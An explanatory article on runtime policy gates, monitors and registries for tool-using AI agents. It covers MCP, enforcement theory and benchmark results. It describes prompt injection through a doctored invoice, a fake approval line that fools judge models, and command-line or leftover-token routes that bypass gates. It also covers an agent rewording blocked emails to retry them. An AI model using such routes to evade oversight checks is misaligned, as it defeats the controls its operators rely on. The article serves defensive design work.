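# Runtime monitoring, policy enforcement and trust registries for AI agents

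## What runtime monitors, policy gates and agent registries do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. It might search a mailbox, read an invoice, pay it, and then choose its next step based on the bank system's response. Its mistakes can therefore move money or leak files, so companies that deploy agents add controls. A monitor observes an agent's actions or written reasoning and raises alerts. A gate sits between the agent and its tools, and allows, blocks or rewrites each proposed action before it takes effect. A trust registry is a directory where others can look up who is responsible for an agent and find attestations, which are signed claims about things such as the agent's owner or permissions. Many of the papers on these controls are preprints from 2026, posted before peer review.

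### How an agent acts on the world

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as running in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. The language model does the planning, but its output has no effect until other software, called the harness, turns it into actions. The harness also feeds the outcomes back to the model as input.

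When a task requires an action, the model emits a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `transfer(to="Hill Roofing", amount=400)`. No money moves until the harness passes the request to a program that can carry it out. A policy gate checks the request before the harness passes it on.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives these programs a common format, though most could in principle use their own. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) dates it to November 2024. By July 2026, its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application that the user runs is called the host. It contains clients, each connected to exactly one tool server, such as one for the mailbox or one for the bank.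 A client sends the message `tools/list` and receives the name, description and expected arguments of every tool on the server. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The tool descriptions go straight into the model's input, so whoever runs a tool server writes part of what the model reads.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. But the protocol has no built-in step for checking a call against policy before it runs, as Microsoft complains, so the host's developer has to build one.

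### One request, from inbox to bank

An imaginary assistant handles its user's email and payments. The user types, "Pay the roofer's invoice and send my accountant a copy." The company that runs the assistant has given it three policies.

1. The recipient rule: no personal data goes to a recipient whom the user has not approved.
2. The daily cap: no more than $1,000 goes to any one recipient in a day.
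3. The revocation rule: the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

The harness gives the model the request and the list of tools. The model emits a call to `search_mail`, and the text of the invoice comes back into its input. That text deserves suspicion because a trusted retrieval tool can still return words that an attacker wrote, as *Agenra* (2026), a preprint on an authorisation language for agents, points out. A doctored invoice could easily tell the model to forward last month's bank statements as well.

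The roofing firm sends its invoices through its own agent, so the harness looks up that agent's identifier in the registry and receives a record of who is responsible for it. A good record identifies the counterparty, but it doesn't show whether the roofer did the work or whether $400 was the agreed price.

Next the model proposes the transfer, and the gate checks it. The preprint *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that suits the daily cap. Let *s* be the state the policy depends on, which for the cap is the total already paid to the roofer today, and let *t* be the proposed tool call. The gate suspends the call and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). If the policy forbids *s′*, the gate blocks the call, keeps *s*, and returns an explanation to the model. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state.

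Suppose the assistant paid the roofer a $700 deposit that morning. Then *s* is 700, and the gate blocks the new call because it would bring the total to $1,100. The model might then propose $300, which brings the total to exactly $1,000 and passes. If the bank's server then times out, nobody knows whether the money moved. The design in *Agenra* counts the attempt against the cap anyway. This protects the cap but may lead the gate to refuse a legitimate payment later in the day.

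The email to the accountant takes a similar path, which *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), also a preprint, describes in detail. The gate builds a structured description of the action, with its type, arguments and surrounding messages, and sends it to a policy engine, the program that evaluates the written rules. The email is sent only if the engine allows it; otherwise, the caller receives the reason for the denial or some other feedback.

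To apply the recipient rule, the engine must receive two facts: the invoice contains the user's home address, and the accountant is on the approved list. To apply the revocation rule, it must receive notice of a revocation before the next email arrives. The gate accepts all these facts without checking them. *Agenra* warns that if someone has corrupted the address directory, the gate will follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address.

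A monitor running alongside these controls might raise an alert because the assistant opened forty bank statements while looking for one invoice, which is unusual even though it breaks none of the three policies. Some monitors use a second language model to judge whether an action breaks a policy, and that model can be wrong. A monitor that cannot block actions may raise its alert only after the transfer has gone through.

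The enforcement boundary determines which operations are visible to a control and which effects it can block, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). In MCP, the full conversation stays with the host, so a gate inside the bank's server can see transfers but not the mailbox, while a gate in the host can see both. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request is now independent, so a gate that enforces a daily cap has to keep its own running total.

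### Miss rate, false-block rate, coverage and assurance

Suppose testers have the assistant attempt 200 actions that break a policy, and the gate lets 10 through. The gate's miss rate, the share of policy-breaking actions that get past it, is 5 per cent. The testers also have the assistant attempt 10,000 permitted actions, and the gate stops 100 of them, so its false-block rate is 1 per cent.

The rates have different denominators, which matters in daily use. If only 20 of some 10,000 actions in a week break a policy, this gate stops 19 of them along with about 100 harmless ones. Roughly five in six of its blocks are mistakes, and users who see that many will want the gate loosened. *Kairos* (2026), a preprint on holding an agent's actions back until a check can clear them, argues that any control limited to yes or no has this problem, because whether an action is authorised often depends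 on where data came from and what the user meant. The control can only approximate the data's origin, and nobody can fully write down the user's intent in advance.

Both rates describe actions that reach the control. Coverage is the share of an agent's possible kinds of action that reach it. If the assistant has eight tools behind the gate, plus a command line and a web browser that bypass it, coverage is 80 per cent. If violations are spread evenly over all ten kinds of action, the gate stops 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 per cent of them, and 24 per cent get through even though the measured miss rate is still 5 per cent. An attacker is unlikely to spread them evenly and could favour the two routes that bypass the gate. *Kairos* points out that gates at the tool-call layer can check only the actions that an agent declares.

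Rules are harder to enforce on a command line, even when its commands pass through the gate. *Tether* (2026), a preprint on a policy engine, includes a rule against uploading a copy of a sensitive file. The engine can apply this rule directly when the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but only approximately when the agent has just a general command line, because each event is then a string of text.

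Assurance is justified confidence that a stated property holds, and a control can be in place without providing much of it. Suppose one gate blocks all 30 violations attempted in its test, and another blocks all 300 in its own. Both vendors can advertise a miss rate of zero, but at 95 per cent confidence the first test rules out only true miss rates above about 10 per cent, while the second rules out those above about 1 per cent. These bounds also assume that future attempts will resemble the tested ones, and an adversary has good reason to try something different.

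### The reference monitor

The idea of a gate goes back to the US Air Force's wish to let people with different security clearances share one computer. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders out. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's concern that someone with a legitimate account could write a program to seize the machine from within. An agent that has read an attacker's text is in a comparable position because it already holds the user's permissions.

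The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in each cell. Anderson attached three requirements and gave a reason for each:

- The mechanism must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards themselves.
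- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the checked program can alter is worthless.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote data by calling the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement turned off, so the check did not always apply. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

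Anderson also warned that teams of hired attackers can find flaws in a system, but if they find none, its security is still unknown. He wrote that a system without security in its original design has "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit", a concern that also applies to adding a policy gate to a finished agent.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a preprint, applies the requirements to agents and concludes that only defences outside the model can be both impossible to bypass and tamper-proof. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never email strangers", depends on the model's compliance and sits in the same stream of text as anything an attacker has inserted. A gate in the harness might meet the requirements. The preprint adds that the requirements test a mechanism, not the whole system around it. Anderson's own model assumed a great deal, including reliable identification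 of every user. Registries are an attempt to supply that identification for agents that interact with other companies' agents.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit as free software in April 2026. It is a convenient example because Microsoft has published its design and a frank list of its limits. Comparable products include NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime-control product that *Tether* refers to, and Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service for agents, which is available as a preview.

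The toolkit sits between the MCP client and the tool servers. According to Microsoft, it scans each tool's description before the model reads it, looking for hidden instructions and for names that imitate a trusted tool. When the model makes a call, the policy engine checks it against rules that the deploying company writes in YAML, a plain configuration format, or in Rego or Cedar, two languages for authorisation rules. The engine then allows the call, denies it or requires approval. The toolkit also inspects what the server returns, so it would check the doctored invoice before the text reached the model. It records each attempt and decision in tamper-evident logs.

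*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) gives every agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score between 0 and 1,000, which falls after violations. In a code sample that shows a simple form of registry lookup, the developer registers an agent under a human sponsor's name and requires a score of at least 700 from any other agent before dealing with it.

A newer module, the Agent Control Specification, defines eight points in the agent's loop where a policy can run, including just before and just after each tool call. Microsoft gives an example close to the recipient rule, in which a Rego policy checks the arguments of an email agent's `send_email` call and denies any external recipient.

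The performance figures come from Microsoft, the toolkit's vendor. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) puts a policy check at under 0.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that this covers only rule evaluation, and that messages between agents on a network take 5 to 50 milliseconds once identity checks and transmission are included. In Microsoft's internal test, a model with safety instructions in its prompt and no gate broke policy on 12 of 45 adversarial prompts (26.67 per cent). *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, repeats a figure of 0.00 per cent for the policy engine. If that figure rests on the same 45 prompts, it is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent.

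The toolkit meets some of Anderson's requirements better than others. It checks every action that the surrounding framework routes through its hooks, but if a developer forgets to load any policies, it allows everything by default, and Microsoft concedes that the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft describes a .NET version that runs in the same process as the agent, which gives weak protection against tampering if the agent can execute code there. The company recommends containers and network restrictions as a further layer. The launch post cites more than 9,500 automated tests, but these fall short of the complete analysis Anderson had in mind for verification.

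The assistant's three policies also have limits. For the recipient rule, the toolkit can search outgoing text for patterns that look like personal data, but it does not connect one permitted action with the next. In Microsoft's own example, an agent reads a customer list and then posts it to a public channel, and each step is allowed on its own. The daily cap needs a running total, and under the Agent Control Specification the host must supply any such history with each request.

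The revocation rule depends on the host in the same way. The toolkit also does not track which access tokens an agent holds or cancel them when a task ends. After the user revokes access, the gate can refuse every email that passes through it, but an assistant that still has a valid mail token and a command line that bypasses the gate can keep sending email.

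## What can be proved about a gate placed before an agent's actions

A more complete toolkit could track access tokens and keep its own running totals, but there are some policies that no gate can enforce. Computer scientists have been working out which ones since 2000, at first for ordinary programs, and most of their results also apply to agents.

### Safety properties

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers any mechanism that follows a program's steps one at a time and stops the program when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a mechanism has information about the program's past steps and its next one, but not about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

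Schneider showed that a policy must therefore meet three conditions before a monitor of this kind can enforce it:

- Each run of the program must comply or fail on its own, without reference to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation through in the hope of a later remedy.
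- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property. The assistant's revocation rule is one, because any run that breaks it contains a first email sent after the revocation, and no later action can unsend that email. Schneider gives a similar example, in which a program may not send messages after it has read a file. He enforces this policy with a machine that has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the machine to the second state, which has no transition for sending a message. The monitor runs this machine alongside the program and stops the program at the first step that the machine has no transition for.

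Other reasonable policies fail one of the conditions. Suppose the user wants nobody to be able to infer her salary from the assistant's emails. Whether an email reveals the salary depends partly on what the assistant would have written if the salary had been different, which can't be determined from a single run. A monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as no emails after the assistant opens a payslip, but that would also stop many harmless emails. A policy that every request must eventually get an answer fails because the answer might still come, however long the wait has been, so no finite stretch of behaviour proves a violation.

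Schneider proved that enforceable policies must be safety properties, and he gave a counterexample to the converse. A rule that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource is a safety property, since the violation is clear by the 61st second. But a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. Stopping the program would work if the limit were 60 program steps instead. Some recent work on agents, including *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), therefore goes too far in describing the enforceable policies as "exactly" the safety properties.

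### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) described the edit automaton, a monitor that can stop a program, suppress its actions or insert actions of its own. They required it to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy. Soundness alone is too easy to achieve. In an earlier technical report, *Edit Automata* (2003), they pointed out that a monitor can enforce any policy by outputting nothing, though this is seldom useful.

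The edit automaton gets its extra power from buffering actions. It intercepts an action, puts it in a buffer, and lets the program continue as if the action had happened. It releases the buffered actions when the whole sequence satisfies the policy, much as a database handles a transaction. For example, a policy might require a program that does anything to eventually write an audit record. This is not a safety property, because a program that hasn't written the record could still do so later. An edit automaton can still enforce the policy by holding back every action until the program writes the record. If the program never writes it, the automaton never releases the actions.

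Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for infinite renewal properties, provided that a computer can check any finite run and that doing nothing counts as compliance. In a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the run so far is valid. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are many other policies.

The method works only if the monitor can simulate an action, and agents often take actions that it cannot simulate. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor cannot simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, and then cancel the message. The same problem arises whenever the agent needs a real result before it can continue. If the gate held back a bank transfer, the harness would have to invent the bank's response, and the model would plan its next step around a payment that had not happened.

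### Payments that cannot be undone

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint posted in July, adapts these results to agents that call tools. Its running example is an email and payments assistant with the same three policies as the assistant in the previous section. The gate cannot take back an action it has allowed.

A gate can't be both sound and transparent when the policy is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Suppose the model proposes to pay the roofer $400. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have interfered with a run in which the confirmation would have come next, so it is not transparent. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money has already gone, so it is not sound. Rewriting the payment doesn't help, because an equivalent payment raises the same problem and a different one changes a run that might have complied.

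In theory, an edit automaton can enforce this policy by holding the payment in its buffer until the confirmation arrives. In practice, this works only if the payment can be delayed and the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment having been made. If the confirmation is the roofer's receipt, the automaton can't enforce the policy this way, because the roofer issues the receipt only after being paid.

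Overlapping payments can defeat even the edit automaton. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that always opens a new resource before closing the last of the old ones. Every resource eventually gets closed, but once the program starts, at least one is always open. If each payment needs its own confirmation, payments can overlap in the same way, and a monitor that waits for a moment when no confirmation is pending would wait forever.

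The company could settle for a related safety property: the assistant makes no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. A gate can enforce this rule, which limits unconfirmed payments to one at a time, but the gate cannot make the confirmation happen. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), also a preprint, raises the wider problem that a system can block unsafe actions without ensuring that the agent completes its task safely. For example, an assistant that never pays the roofer complies with all three of its policies.

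### What a gate can enforce when its facts are right

Ray's first theorem gives the gate perfect information. It has a record of every action that took effect, the action the model now proposes, and correct yes-or-no answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. Under these conditions, a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if two things are true. The policy must be a safety property, and the gate's memory must be able to separate histories that are still acceptable from those that are not. In Ray's model, that memory consists of a fixed set of states, a few stored values, and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient or other key. (The theorem excludes the policy that forbids everything.)

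One half of the proof shows how to build a gate that tracks the history and refuses any step that would make an acceptable history unacceptable. The other half generalises the argument about payments. If a policy is not a safety property, there is a forbidden endless run whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of a permitted run. A transparent gate has to allow each step, because the run might still turn out to be permitted, so it allows the whole forbidden run. Ray shows that a gate cannot avoid this by rewriting actions or making random choices. Asking a human to approve actions fits the theorem only if the human's answers always keep the run acceptable, and Ray proves nothing about humans who make mistakes.

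The daily cap and the revocation rule both pass the test. For the cap, the gate keeps one counter for each combination of recipient and day. For the revocation rule, it keeps a single flag, which the revocation sets, and blocks every email after that. In both cases the enforcement is exact, with no misses and no false blocks, as long as the facts that reach the gate are correct. That condition can fail in several ways:

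- A faulty clock that reports a new day too early starts a fresh counter, and the roofer can receive another $1,000.
- If the gate counts by account number and the roofer has two accounts, he can receive $2,000.
- If the notice of revocation arrives two minutes late, the gate allows two minutes of emails while following its rule perfectly.
- "Send" has to include every way of sending a message. Schneider warned that some of these may lie deep inside the system, and that the person who writes the policy must find them all.
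- When a payment times out, counting it against the cap keeps the gate sound but gives up transparency.

### Checking the rules before anyone relies on them

A company with hundreds of rules would want to analyse them in advance. It would at least want to know whether a rule set can ever block anything, since a mistake in a condition might make that condition impossible to satisfy.

Ray proves that no program can predict, for every rule set, what the rules will do over all possible runs if the rules can use two counters and can raise, lower and test each one for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Someone could therefore write a rule set that blocks an action only if a particular program eventually halts, and no general method exists for telling whether programs halt. A gate can still enforce these rules, because each check needs only the current values of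 the counters.

The question becomes answerable if the rules are more restricted. In the fragment that Ray analyses, counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and a rule about one recipient refers only to that recipient's counter. Once a total has passed $1,000, it stays above it, so the analysis can treat $1,001 and $5 million as the same value. Since recipients do not affect one another, any possible breach of the cap can also occur in a run with just one recipient. The memory the analysis needs then grows polynomially with the length of the rules, although the running time may still grow exponentially.

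The daily cap and the revocation rule both fit. Each day starts a new counter, so no counter has to be reset to zero. A refund that lowers the running total would not fit, and neither would a rule that the roofer must never receive more than the electrician. It might still be possible to analyze a particular rule set of this kind, but Ray's guarantee doesn't cover it.

### The recipient rule depends on a judge

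The recipient rule is also a safety property, but the gate has to rely on a fallible judge to recognise personal data. Ray's second theorem describes the best a gate can do with a judge of a given quality.

Suppose the judge gives each email a low, medium or high risk score, and that tests produce the following invented results.

| Judge's score | Emails that break the rule | Permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
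| Low | 5% | 80% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% |
| High | 80% | 5% |

If the gate blocks only high-scoring actions, its miss rate is 20 per cent and its false-block rate is 5 per cent. If it also blocks medium-scoring actions, the miss rate falls to 5 per cent and the false-block rate rises to 20 per cent. A company that wants a miss rate of 10 per cent can block all the high-scoring actions and a random two-thirds of the medium-scoring ones, which gives a false-block rate of 15 per cent.

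The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, implies that no rule using the same scores can improve on that 15 per cent. The best rule first blocks actions whose scores are most common among violations relative to permitted actions, then blocks those with progressively lower ratios until the miss rate falls to the level the company will tolerate. Ray points out that the limit applies to any wrapper or combination of rules that uses the same information.

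To do better, the gate needs more information, such as whether the recipient's address came from the user or from text in an incoming email. Extra information can never worsen the best possible rule, although it can worsen a particular judge that uses it poorly. The theorem also assumes a fixed mix of emails that the gate does not influence. If the assistant starts handling medical records, the percentages in the table and the best available tradeoff will both change.

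### Errors add up over a long task

An agent may take a hundred steps to finish a task, and one missed violation may be enough to do the damage. Let *b* be the gate's miss rate, *q* the share of the agent's proposals that break the policy, and *H* the number of steps. At any one step, the chance that the agent proposes a violation and the gate misses it is *q* times *b*. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss in the whole task is

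1 − (1 − qb)^H.

If a gate misses 5 per cent of violations and an agent breaks the policy in 1 per cent of its proposals, the chance of at least one miss over 100 steps is about 4.9 per cent. If every proposal breaks the policy, that chance rises to 64 per cent in only 20 steps. An assistant might do this if an attacker's text has taken it over, or if it keeps rewording a forbidden email after each block. To reduce the chance of a miss in those 20 steps to 1 per cent, the company would have to cut the gate's miss rate from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

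The formula rests on four assumptions, and the answer can change a great deal when one of them fails.

**The formula assumes that the steps are independent.** Suppose instead that the judge's errors cluster, perhaps because it misses every address in a certain format. In the extreme case, the chance of a miss in the 20-step task falls from 64 to 5 per cent, but when the gate fails it misses all 20 violations. At the opposite extreme, the errors never coincide, and every 20-step task contains exactly one miss. A simpler upper bound on the chance of a miss, *H* times *q* times *b*, holds whether or not the steps are independent. It gives 5 per cent for the 100-step task, close to the formula's answer, but 100 per cent for the 20-step task, which is no help.

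The calculation assumes that the share of violations stays the same, but a hostile email could raise it from 1 per cent to 100 per cent partway through a task. If all 100 steps were violations, the gate would have a 99.4 per cent chance of missing at least one.

A gate's miss rate may change with the kind of content it checks. If a company measures a miss rate of 5 per cent on short English emails and then has the assistant forward long scanned contracts, that figure may be a poor guide to the miss rate on the contracts.

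**Blocks do not affect what the agent proposes next.** This assumption is implausible for an agent that is told why each action was denied and then tries again.

### When a block changes what happens next

Ray shows how much the last assumption matters with a small example of two assistants. Each proposes an email, which breaks the policy half the time. The judge gives every email the same score, so the scores don't help identify violations. If the email goes out, each assistant follows it with something harmless. Without a gate, the two assistants produce identical logs.

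A gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first email from both assistants. The first assistant responds to the block with a harmless action, which the gate can safely allow. The second proposes a new email that again breaks the policy half the time, so the gate has to block that too. On average, the gate wrongly blocks half a permitted action per task with the first assistant and one with the second. The ungated logs and the judge's scores could not have revealed this difference, and Ray proves that no method of analysing them can recover it in general.

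A company therefore has to run the agent with the gate in place to find out what the gate will do. In Ray's reruns of a live agent, some attacks succeeded only when the gate was present, because a block had changed what the agent did next. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), another preprint, reports that blocking certain actions raised an agent's task success rate.

A company could calculate the best possible gate if it could describe, using a finite number of situations, how its agent responds to every block. Ray does this for an invented two-step model in which a blocked agent makes one more proposal. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it breaks the policy 60 per cent of the time if the first proposal had a high score and 2 per cent of the time if the first had a low one. A gate that remembers the first score can use it to judge the second proposal. With a 5 per cent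 limit on the chance of a violation getting through, the best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 permitted actions per task, compared with 1.14 for the best gate that applies the same score thresholds at both steps. The corresponding probabilities are unknown for the benchmark agent in Ray's experiments.

### A certificate for the risk of a miss

A company can choose a threshold with a guarantee even if it doesn't know how its judge's scores are distributed. Ray uses an existing method, conformal risk control, which needs a collection of real violations.

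Suppose the company has 199 emails that break the recipient rule, and it wants the gate to miss no more than 5 per cent of such emails. It has the judge score all 199 and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The gate blocks any email that scores at or above the threshold. A new violation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the enlarged ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. The 5 per cent limit holds even with a poor judge, but a poor judge will need a low threshold and will block many permitted emails.

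For a task with many steps, the method divides the allowed risk among them. A 5 per cent limit over 100 steps leaves 0.05 per cent for each step, and the company then needs at least 1,999 known violations to set a threshold. If it has fewer, the method blocks everything.

The certificate limits misses but not false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it. When Ray tested 23 judges with a target of 5 per cent, every one ended up with this useless rule because the calibration sets contained too few violations. A buyer shown a certificate should therefore also ask for the false-block rate.

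A company can avoid dividing the risk by calibrating on whole recorded tasks instead of single actions. In principle, as few as 19 tasks could then be enough for a 5 per cent target. But the company has to assume that whole future tasks will resemble the recorded ones, which is a stronger assumption than that individual violations will resemble each other.

Both versions require exchangeability, meaning that the violations or tasks used for calibration and those met in deployment are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The single-action version does not need the steps within a task to be independent. But if the company adds a new tool, or if the agent rewords its emails after a block, the new violations may no longer resemble the old ones, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. The 5 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected,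 so the true miss rate could be higher with an unlucky set of 199 emails.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker has a strong incentive to break exchangeability, and can sometimes do so without changing the forbidden action. For example, the invoice might include a line claiming that an administrator has already approved the email. The email would still send the user's home address to a stranger, but the judge would receive text that makes it look safer. In one of Ray's tests, a short addition of this kind raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

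Ray gives a bound for this situation. If the attacker can raise the chance of a miss at any one step by at most *η*, the risk over a whole task of *H* steps is at most the original target plus *H* times *η*. With a target of 5 per cent, 20 steps and an *η* of 1 percentage point, the bound is 25 per cent. Over 100 steps it is 105 per cent, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

The company can restore the original guarantee by subtracting *η* from the risk allowed at each step. In the 20-step example, each step is allowed a risk of only 0.25 per cent, so *η* must be smaller than that. The company must also prove that no attack of the permitted size can raise the risk by more than *η*. Trying out attacks cannot prove this, as Anderson's warning about hired attackers implies. Ray lists a method for verifying such a limit as an open problem. If an attacker can make violations get the same scores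 as permitted emails, the only gate with no misses is again the one that blocks everything.

The daily cap and the revocation rule do not have this weakness, because the gate applies them without consulting the judge. For example, a claim of prior approval in the roofer's invoice does not change the day's total.

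## Benchmark experiments on rule-based policy enforcement

Enforcing a rule like the daily cap requires no judgment that an attacker could influence. The rule's usefulness in practice depends on whether its author wrote it correctly and how many legitimate tasks it blocks. Researchers have measured both on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

### What the benchmarks count as success

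AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks in four settings: banking, the chat program Slack, travel and a general office workspace. In the attacked runs, a tool result contains planted instructions meant to steer the agent towards the attacker's goal. AgentDojo scores these runs on both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

STAC is a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which each tool call looks harmless but the sequence causes damage. For example, an assistant might add a new address to its contacts and later send a file to all of them. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful last step. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates above 90 per cent.

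In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. A second model plays the customer, and a long policy document sets out what the agent may do. The benchmark checks whether the database ended up in the right state, so an agent that cancels a non-refundable ticket fails the task even if the customer is happy. Because the score depends on both competence and compliance with the policy, a check that blocks a forbidden action can raise it.

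### Checks on a single call

AgentSpec and Progent are languages for writing rules about the call an agent is about to make. The developer names a tool and a condition on its arguments. When the model proposes a call to that tool, the engine tests the condition and then allows or blocks the call. A rule for the assistant might be:

`deny transfer if amount > 1000`

This is weaker than the daily cap because it does not count the $700 the roofer received in the morning. Some AgentSpec rules refer to earlier events, but most rules in both languages concern the current call.

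Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran AgentSpec on τ-bench as a comparison for their own system in the preprint *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Open-weight models had an average policy-conformance score of 38 per cent without any gate and 82 per cent with AgentSpec. For one of these models, Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec also raised task success in the retail domain from 26 to 37 per cent. AgentSpec's own developers might have obtained better results with it.

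*Reason Less, Verify More* tested four simple checks on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Each check reads the database as well as the proposed call. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible. The other three enforce the baggage allowance, stop the agent from changing the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. A similar check for the assistant would block payment of an invoice that the bank's records show as paid.

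GPT-4o-mini, a small model, made five attempts at each of 50 tasks. Its success rate was 29.6 per cent without the checks and 42.0 per cent with them, and the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A repeat of the experiment with fifteen new attempts per task produced almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

The checks helped because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without reporting an error. In 78 per cent of the failures the team observed, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so nothing prompted the agent to try again. A check blocks such a change and returns an explanation. The success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, and the change on the other 24 was small enough to be chance. The explanations may account for part of the gain, but the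 experiment did not test blocks without them.

On the shop tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls, similar checks made no clear difference. The checks also did not help on one airline task, where the agent repeatedly hit the same block and failed all five attempts. The gain also depended heavily on the choice of tasks, rising from 12 points to 30 on eight tasks selected for this kind of mistake.

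A stronger model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes, and the checks raised its success rate from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. The team did not repeat that experiment, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

### Rules on the order of calls

Kamath and colleagues built their own system, Agent-C, for rules such as "confirm who the customer is before opening an order". An equivalent rule for the assistant, in simplified notation, is:

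`before transfer(to=p): confirm_payee(p) must have returned "yes"`

Agent-C keeps a list of the agent's calls, their results and the relevant state of the tools. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list and turns the list and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether such formulas can be true, then checks whether the extended list would break a rule.

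If a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model try again. With a public-weights model, it can regenerate only the part of the call that caused the problem, such as a single argument, while making the same choice less likely. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C requests a whole new call. It repeats this until a call complies or it reaches a retry limit.

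On τ-bench, Agent-C raised conformance to 100 per cent for every model. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4 per cent and GPT-5 scored 83.7 per cent. Kamath and colleagues also tested the models against customers who try to cheat, for instance by asking for a refund to an account they didn't pay from. In the retail version of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful more than 20 per cent of the time without a gate and never with Agent-C.

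Perfect conformance is expected from an engine that refuses every call its rules forbid. It shows that the engine works, but is little evidence of whether the rules were good. Task success is better evidence of that, because bad rules would have lowered it. Success rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Qwen3-32B gained much more in the shop, from 26 to 53 per cent.

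### Rules on where data came from

A rule about the order of actions would not help much with the doctored invoice. The assistant reads an invoice, opens a bank statement and sends an email, and it might do the same things in the same order when the invoice is genuine. A more useful rule would check whether text from the invoice led to the email and whether the email contains data from the statement.

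FORGE, the tool described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records these connections in a graph. Every message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, with a line from each earlier event that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language from database research. One of them reads:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule blocks an action if it sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules pass the labels along, so anything that depends on a tainted event is also tainted. If the assistant summarises the invoice and hands the summary to a second agent, which writes the email, the email is still tainted.

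FORGE assumes that whatever a model writes depends on every message in its input, so anything the assistant writes with an untrusted invoice in its input is labeled as tainted. The rule above would block even the email the user asked for, because the invoice is untrusted, contains her home address and is going to an outside accountant. A usable policy needs an exception for approved recipients.

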